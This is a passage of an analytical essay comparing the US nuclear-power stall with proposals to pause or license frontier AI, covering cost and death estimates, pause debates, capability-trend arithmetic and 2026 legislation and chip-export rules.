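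The indirect costs are larger. Heninger combined published death and emission rates for each fuel with the US government's estimate that each ton of carbon dioxide causes $51 in climate damage.

| Estimated yearly benefit of the extra nuclear power | If it replaced coal | If it replaced natural gas |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper electricity | $16 billion | Close to zero |
| Climate damage avoided | $30 billion | $20 billion |
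| Early deaths from air pollution avoided | 20,000 | 2,000 |

At these rates, the extra reactors would themselves cause about 20 deaths a year. Whether the coal or gas rate applies depends on the decade. In the 1980s, extra reactors would more likely have replaced coal. Today they would more likely replace gas, because coal's share of US electricity fell from 45 percent in 2010 to 20 percent in 2022. Over forty years, deaths would total 800,000 at the coal rate and 80,000 at the gas rate.

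The effects of losing nuclear power can be measured more directly in Germany, which closed working reactors. According to a study that Heninger cites, shutting half of them caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The closures also added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, against $0.2 billion gained from less nuclear waste and accident risk.

Heninger still calls the period since 1978 "hardly catastrophic", which is fair as a description of American society. But a stall can cause thousands of deaths a year without anyone noticing a catastrophe, and that is much of the case for treating the nuclear stall as a warning.

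### Fifty years or a thousand

Some critics of an AI pause fear that it would never end. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated in 2023 that AI had about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world. He also thought that without AI there was a more than 50 percent chance that within a century "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela". He was thinking of engineered pandemics, economic stagnation and authoritarian politics, and expected new technology to change the situation before they reached a crisis.

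Heninger replies that these problems are real but that the risk is far below 50 percent. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century. This only partly answers Alexander, whose 50 percent includes poverty and misrule that humanity would survive. Alexander also thought short, carefully designed pauses could improve the odds considerably, and he did not conclude that companies should press ahead because 20 is less than 50.

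Nora Belrose, who also wrote against a pause in 2023, worried that enforcing a long ban would take a global government, which would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett worried that the regulatory ratchet would turn a pause meant to be short into an indefinite one. He thought this could hold back AI research for perhaps 50 years under existing institutions, but argued that holding it back for 1,000 years would probably take a worldwide police state. He accepted that an AI catastrophe would be worse, but thought the evidence for one was too abstract to justify building such a state.

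Most of the pauses in Heninger's historical evidence lasted about 50 years, and he agrees that they are little evidence that a pause could last 1,000. He doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation, because any institution survives only if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping. That is a good objection to the police state, but it does not show that ordinary regulation would last. If Barnett and Heninger are both right, nobody knows how to stop AI for a thousand years, and a pause can delay it by decades at most.

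In a later comment, Barnett questions whether one field can stall alone. As he understands it, most advocates of a pause want to limit AI companies' supply of advanced chips. Robot makers need the same chips to train their machines, so robotics would slow too. By contrast, when reactors stalled, utilities could get the same electricity from coal and gas.

### Reactors stalled, bombs did not

*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) argues that nuclear history is a reason to keep governments away from AI. Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, says governments crippled civilian nuclear power while building nuclear weapons. He expects them to do the same with AI, restricting useful products while pursuing dangerous uses of their own.

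The stall affected reactors, the less dangerous half of nuclear technology, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy it for AI. Governments did restrain nuclear weapons to some extent. Heninger points out that only about ten countries have them, far fewer than could, and that the most powerful test explosion was in 1961. But those limits came largely from treaties and governments' own decisions, and had little to do with the licensing system that stalled reactors.

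Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied on LessWrong that people who want regulation against extinction risk already know how often regulation fails, but support it because they think the world is in even more danger without it. He compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. He supports only some kinds of regulation. At a minimum, he wants companies to be required to tell the public what their most capable internal systems can do and why they expect those systems to behave as intended. His most extreme proposal is to move all AGI research into a single United Nations project.

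Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, was not persuaded that the alternative is worse. He thinks regulation strict enough to satisfy people who consider extinction likely has a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself. It could lead to totalitarian rule, or put governments in charge of alignment when they would do it worse than companies. Kokotajlo asked which actual proposals carried that risk, and said he had often warned about regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Their views are closer than this exchange suggests, since Kokotajlo also rejects the indiscriminate obstruction that Lowenstein proposed.

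Another reader asked Tabarrok why anyone should trust companies more than governments when companies look only to the next quarter's profit. He answered that markets give owners a reason to think ahead. A retiring farmer won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, while a politician nearing a term limit has nothing to sell. But the farm loses value because its buyer inherits the damage. A company that endangers strangers loses value only if someone can make it pay, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

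### The people who would die waiting

A long delay could also mean that people alive today die of diseases that advanced AI would have cured. Barnett argued in the same discussion that, because about 0.7 percent of people die each year, a one-year pause must reduce the risk of extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for those who care mainly about people alive today.

The same reasoning extends to longer pauses. If 0.7 percent of today's population dies each year, a pause of n years must reduce the risk by at least

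1 − 0.993^n.

The bar is about 7 percentage points for a ten-year pause and 30 for a fifty-year pause. The true figure for fifty years would be higher, because the people now living would grow old. But the formula makes the extreme assumption that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the bar for a one-year pause would fall to 0.07 points.

Kokotajlo thinks a one-year pause around the time companies reach AGI would raise the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points, far more than Barnett's threshold. He guesses that it would provide about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Barnett puts the total risk at not much more than 10 percent, so he finds it hard to believe that any single measure could reduce it that much. He accepts that a one-year pause might be worthwhile but doubts the explanations he has heard of how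 it would help.

The nuclear stall is a poor model for the pause Kokotajlo describes because it lasted decades and nobody chose when it would begin or end. Alexander estimates the risk at 20 percent, so even a fifty-year halt that removed all of it would fall short of the 30-point bar. Someone who also counts future generations could still favour such a halt, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a delay would only postpone the benefits. Barnett has said he doesn't want to sacrifice everyone he knows for a slightly better chance of preserving the species.

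### Ten coin tosses

Alexander has also explained why someone might regret what happened to nuclear power and still fear AI. Suppose a society takes ten gambles on technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly. About five go badly and kill people, but most of the population survives to enjoy the other five. If each gamble instead carries an even chance of extinction, the chance of surviving all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. A gambler who stakes everything on every toss goes broke the same way, even when each bet looks favourable on average.

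Critics of the argument dispute the odds, which do matter a great deal. If each gamble carries a 20 percent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving ten is about 11 percent. If each carries a 1 percent chance, it is about 90 percent. Others say the same logic favours many small bets, with developers releasing AI step by step and slowing down if something goes wrong. That works only if an early failure is survivable and people recognize it as a warning.

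Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident so far, did limited harm. Even the highest estimate of its deaths, 985,000, is about the number coal pollution would cause in fifty years at the rate Heninger estimates. A person can therefore think the NRC made electricity dirtier and more expensive for little gain in safety, and still want a similar obstacle for frontier AI. That position assumes that AI carries a substantial risk of extinction and that delay would reduce the risk by enough to outweigh the benefits lost. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people now alive.

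Opponents of nuclear power also believed that they were preventing a catastrophe, so strong fear of AI does not prove that stalling it would prevent one. Delay may not reduce the risk if nobody finds a way to make AI safe in the meantime, though everyone would still gain extra years before the disaster.

A newer proposal, Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, assumes similarly high stakes but recommends nearly the opposite of Lowenstein's plan. Lowenstein wanted barriers to innovation immediately and did not much care whether the regulator understood AI. *Radical Optionality* starts from a distinct possibility that AI will change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within years or decades, so almost anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly is worth doing. But the first measures it recommends, such as reporting requirements, are meant to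 make governments better able to regulate AI "without creating significant barriers to innovation".

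## Would the same mechanisms slow frontier AI?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum described what a literal repeat of the nuclear stall would look like. Governments would keep changing the rules for AI, forcing developers to stop large training runs halfway. AI would then become too expensive to compete with human workers and never take off. When governments later relaxed the rules, the industry would not recover, because the skilled people would have left and nobody would know how to build large language models at a reasonable cost. The commenter was unsure whether people who cite reactors as a warning about AI mean anything this specific, and thought medical research would be a better example of regulation holding back progress. Each step in this scenario depends on features of reactors that AI only partly shares.

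### Construction time and payback

When regulators changed the rules for a half-built reactor, workers sometimes had to tear out finished parts. An AI developer who has to interrupt a training run can save the model and resume later. A new rule might still force the developer to retrain the model, but AI companies replace their models so often that they can usually design the next one to meet the rule from the start.

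A commenter on Heninger's essay for AI Impacts argued that slow payback had made strict nuclear rules politically possible. A reactor takes six to eight years to build and longer to earn back its cost, so support for the investment is hard to win. The commenter thought strict rules would have met more resistance if a reactor took one year to build and two to break even. A developer can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover the cost a few years later.

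Interest also adds much less to the cost of a short project. In the earlier illustration, at 8 percent interest, stretching Sequoyah's construction from 5 years to 13 made the plant 43 percent more expensive. At the same rate, stretching a one-year AI project to two years adds about 4 percent. If the developer has already spent all the money and then waits a year for a licence, the wait adds about 8 percent, but the larger loss is that the model may be out of date by then.

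Data centres are more like reactors, because companies pay for them years before they earn the money back. Goldman Sachs expects Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to spend $5.3 trillion on capital investment from 2025 through 2030, according to *The axis of US decline* (Pethokoukis, 2026). A rule that left finished data centres idle would be very expensive for their owners, who would be paying for chips that lost value every month.

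### Large sites and few suppliers

Rick Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) draws lessons for AI from three of Heninger's case studies, on nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming) and trials that infect vaccinated volunteers. He blames safety oversight for a tenfold rise in US reactor costs, which is more than the cost studies support, but most of his lessons don't depend on that number. He expects the nuclear case to be a better guide if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that is easy to track.

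Heninger notes that at several stages of the AI supply chain, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work, so a government would have few companies to control. But Korzekwa points out that while anyone can recognize a nuclear plant early in its construction, a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. An inspector would need access to the company's records or its chips to tell the difference.

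Another reader complained that Heninger had listed successful bans and left out the failures, such as the prohibition of alcohol, the war on drugs, the fight against illegal file-sharing and China's attempt to keep silk production to itself. The reader suggested that these bans failed because people could make or copy the goods secretly and with few resources. Training a frontier model is harder to do that way, as building a reactor is, but people can copy a finished model much as they share files, so a restriction has to take effect before anyone publishes or steals the model. Better algorithms could also reduce the computing power needed for training, though Heninger expects such improvements to slow during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries.

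### Who gains from building

Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a utility cannot sell. Korzekwa's biggest reason to doubt that his three cases show strong resistance to temptation is this kind of uncertainty about who could profit. He expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create. In 2023 he estimated annual funding for AI at around $100 billion. The Goldman Sachs forecast works out at almost $900 billion a year for four companies. Not all of that is for AI, but these companies have far more to lose from a stall than a utility that could build a coal plant instead.

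Governments may also resist a stall because they want the technology for themselves. In 2023, Heninger, replying to a reader, thought governments believed that AI would be significant but not extremely advantageous. He noted that a British strategy document mentioned AI 15 times, "nuclear" 43 times and "cyber" 45 times. But in September 2026, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence [AI that far exceeds human abilities] wins", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A government that believes this is unlikely to let a licensing agency hold its own companies back for decades.

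### Skills and sales

When utilities stopped ordering reactors, the industry also stopped learning how to build them cheaply. Korzekwa writes that each doubling of total production usually lowers the cost by a constant fraction. US reactors seem to have followed this pattern until about 1970. Korzekwa is very uncertain whether limits on the use of AI would slow its development in the same way, because developers may be able to make dangerous systems while releasing very little.

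Evidence from 2026 makes that worry more serious. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. A company that could not sell its best model could therefore still use it to build a better one. It would lose revenue, which might eventually slow it down, but it would not lose its skilled staff the way reactor builders did.

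### Public fear

Korzekwa expects the power of social norms to be the lesson that best carries over to AI. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would lose its standing in medicine, and an executive who even suggested building a reactor outside the safety rules would risk seriously damaging their reputation. In 2023 he thought norms in AI were not yet that strong, though the public seemed ready to support some limits.

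Scientists may find it harder to create a taboo in AI than in a small field like geoengineering. Geoengineering research was rare until Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, published a paper on it in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A taboo in a small field can evidently depend on a few respected people. AI research is already a large field, and many people have built careers in it.

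An AI accident might change public opinion faster, but not necessarily in a useful direction. Korzekwa notes that Chernobyl was a good argument for designing reactors responsibly, yet much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. Fear alone also doesn't explain why US nuclear power stalled, since utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors four years before Three Mile Island.

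### The stall stopped at the border

France, South Korea and China kept building reactors after the United States stopped. Korzekwa stresses that norms and rules differ even between neighbours such as Italy, which banned nuclear power, and France, which accepted it. Fear does cross borders to some extent. In a Chinese government survey in 2017, six years after the Fukushima accident, only 40 percent of respondents supported nuclear power. China was not starting new plants at the time, though it later resumed.

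Heninger thinks a stall in one country can still slow a technology worldwide, because preventing invention is easier than preventing copying. A small Chinese reactor cooled by molten salt is modeled on an American experiment from 1965–1969, and another Chinese design is modeled on a German plant that opened in 1967. If American companies stopped inventing, foreign AI developers might likewise have less to copy. But a country that could only copy and scale up existing AI systems might still make dangerous ones.

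US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a domestic AI pause while the government seeks an international ban on superintelligence. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Trump rejects what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### What a year's delay would do

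METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. A 12-month licensing delay would span 12/3.6, or about 3.3, doublings, and

2^3.3 ≈ 10.

The best public models tested could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend held, models a year later would complete tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

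If every AI developer in the world had to pause once for 12 months, no company would lose ground to another. At any later date, the best models would handle tasks a tenth as long as they would have without the pause, but the world would reach each level of capability only one year later. Whether the pause made anyone safer would depend on how people used the year.

A wait before every new generation would have a larger effect. If every six months of development were followed by a 12-month review, and developers could not start on the next model until it ended, they would need 18 months to make six months' progress. The doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 10.8. But if the licence covered only public release, developers could keep working during the review, and the main effect would be a growing gap between public models and the companies' internal ones.

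If only one country imposes the 12-month wait, its developers fall a year behind where they would have been. Suppose they start six months ahead, with models that handle tasks about three times as long as foreign models can. A year later they are six months behind, and foreign models handle tasks about three times as long as theirs. The gap could be smaller, because foreign progress might slow once there was less to copy.

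The trend may not hold in either case. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an earlier METR update, also put growth at about tenfold a year but forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against a slowdown. Task length also omits much of what makes AI useful or dangerous. The gains are clearest on work that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

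### One system may be enough

Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two plants are about twice as bad as one. By that reasoning, preventing half of all planned reactors prevents about half the harm. Korzekwa warns that AI may be different because a single powerful system could put the whole world at risk. If so, a policy as effective as the one that stalled American reactors would still be inadequate.

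The difference is between adding up risks and waiting for the first dangerous system. If n projects would reach a dangerous level of capability at times T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, the danger begins at

min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

The date when AI first reaches a given capability depends on the fastest project, so stopping all the others would not change it. Slowing the fastest project would delay that date only until the next-fastest project got there. The US nuclear stall left about a hundred reactors running, which was compatible with its purpose because each had passed a safety review and could do only limited harm. But exempting even one project might defeat the purpose of an AI pause.

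A partial stall could still reduce risk by leaving fewer projects. If each of ten projects independently had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 18 percent, compared with 2 percent for one project. But the stall would have to include the leading developers, who are also best able to pay for compliance staff and lobbyists.

### Votes against data centres

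Local opposition to AI is already winning votes. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and opponents of the centres won nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained mostly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

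Pethokoukis, who favours rapid economic growth, argues that anti-nuclear politics is returning, with the same activists now opposing nuclear power, data centres and AI. He reports that about 200 environmental groups, including Greenpeace USA, have demanded a halt to new US data centres. He also has "little doubt" that some activists see data centres as a way to attack the nuclear revival, because technology companies are paying for new reactors and for restarting the undamaged one at Three Mile Island, but he gives little evidence of that motive. The Sierra Club, his main example of continuing opposition to nuclear power, did not sign the demand for a halt.

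So far, the votes have impeded AI locally without slowing it overall. Pethokoukis himself cites Goldman Sachs's finding that private data-centre construction has accelerated sharply. Protesters also defeated proposed reactors at Ravenswood and Bodega Bay in the 1960s, yet utilities ordered more reactors than ever in the early 1970s. Opponents became much more powerful when they could challenge rules that applied to every plant. Data centres are also easier to relocate than power stations, because companies can train models far from their customers.

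### Europe postpones its rules

The European Union loosened some AI rules and tightened others in a single amendment to its AI Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first duties for "high-risk" AI systems were due to apply, and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. These duties mainly concern AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, so the delay is weak evidence of how Europe would regulate the training of frontier models. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people.

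### Would Congress require a licence?

A bill proposed by Sanders and Casar is the closest American counterpart to reactor licensing. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department made safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public release, much as utilities once needed a construction permit and then an operating licence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty similar to that for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

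The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues from both parties, would license evaluators instead of developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), large developers would have to register and publish a safety framework, and the very largest would also have to hire a licensed evaluator. Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators under this draft could certify themselves and would compete to be the least demanding.

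| Proposal | Must a developer get approval? | How could the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes, before public release, with plans due before development | By refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act | No | By an emergency order, lasting 45 days at first and then 90, which it can renew |
| Anthropic's draft | No | By persuading a federal court |

Several features of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would work against a nuclear-style ratchet. Emergency orders would expire unless the government made a new finding of imminent danger. If a developer demanded a hearing, the government would have to justify the order, whereas a reactor builder had to convince the regulator. The act also defines acceptable safety as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a regulator could not pursue every small reduction in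 risk regardless of the benefits lost. Officials could raise the computing-power threshold at which the rules apply, but could not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress might have to change the law to cover them.

The bill could still make evaluators overcautious. An evaluator could lose its licence for verifying a model that turned out to have inadequate protection, but the listed grounds do not include being too strict. Korzekwa sees the same imbalance in nuclear regulation. However, AI developers would choose and pay their evaluators, so a strict one might lose customers.

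The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on frontier AI. That would remove a kind of obstacle that mattered at Shoreham, where New York State helped keep a finished reactor from operating. For now, federal reviews of new frontier models are voluntary under an order Trump signed shortly before June 2026 (Mollenkamp, CQ Roll Call). The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later step. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing in September for a vote on their own AI bill. None of these proposals is slowing any developer yet.

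### Chips for Chinese developers

The United States does require a licence for one part of the AI supply chain. Since 19 November 2026, owners of data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a licence for their advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using foreign data centres to run chips they could not import.

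The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The claim comes from unnamed sources, Moonshot may not lose all access, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. Still, of the 2026 policies, this one has the best chance of slowing frontier development, because it controls something that developers need and only a few companies make. It would slow Chinese companies but not their American rivals, whereas nuclear regulation held back American builders while other countries kept building.
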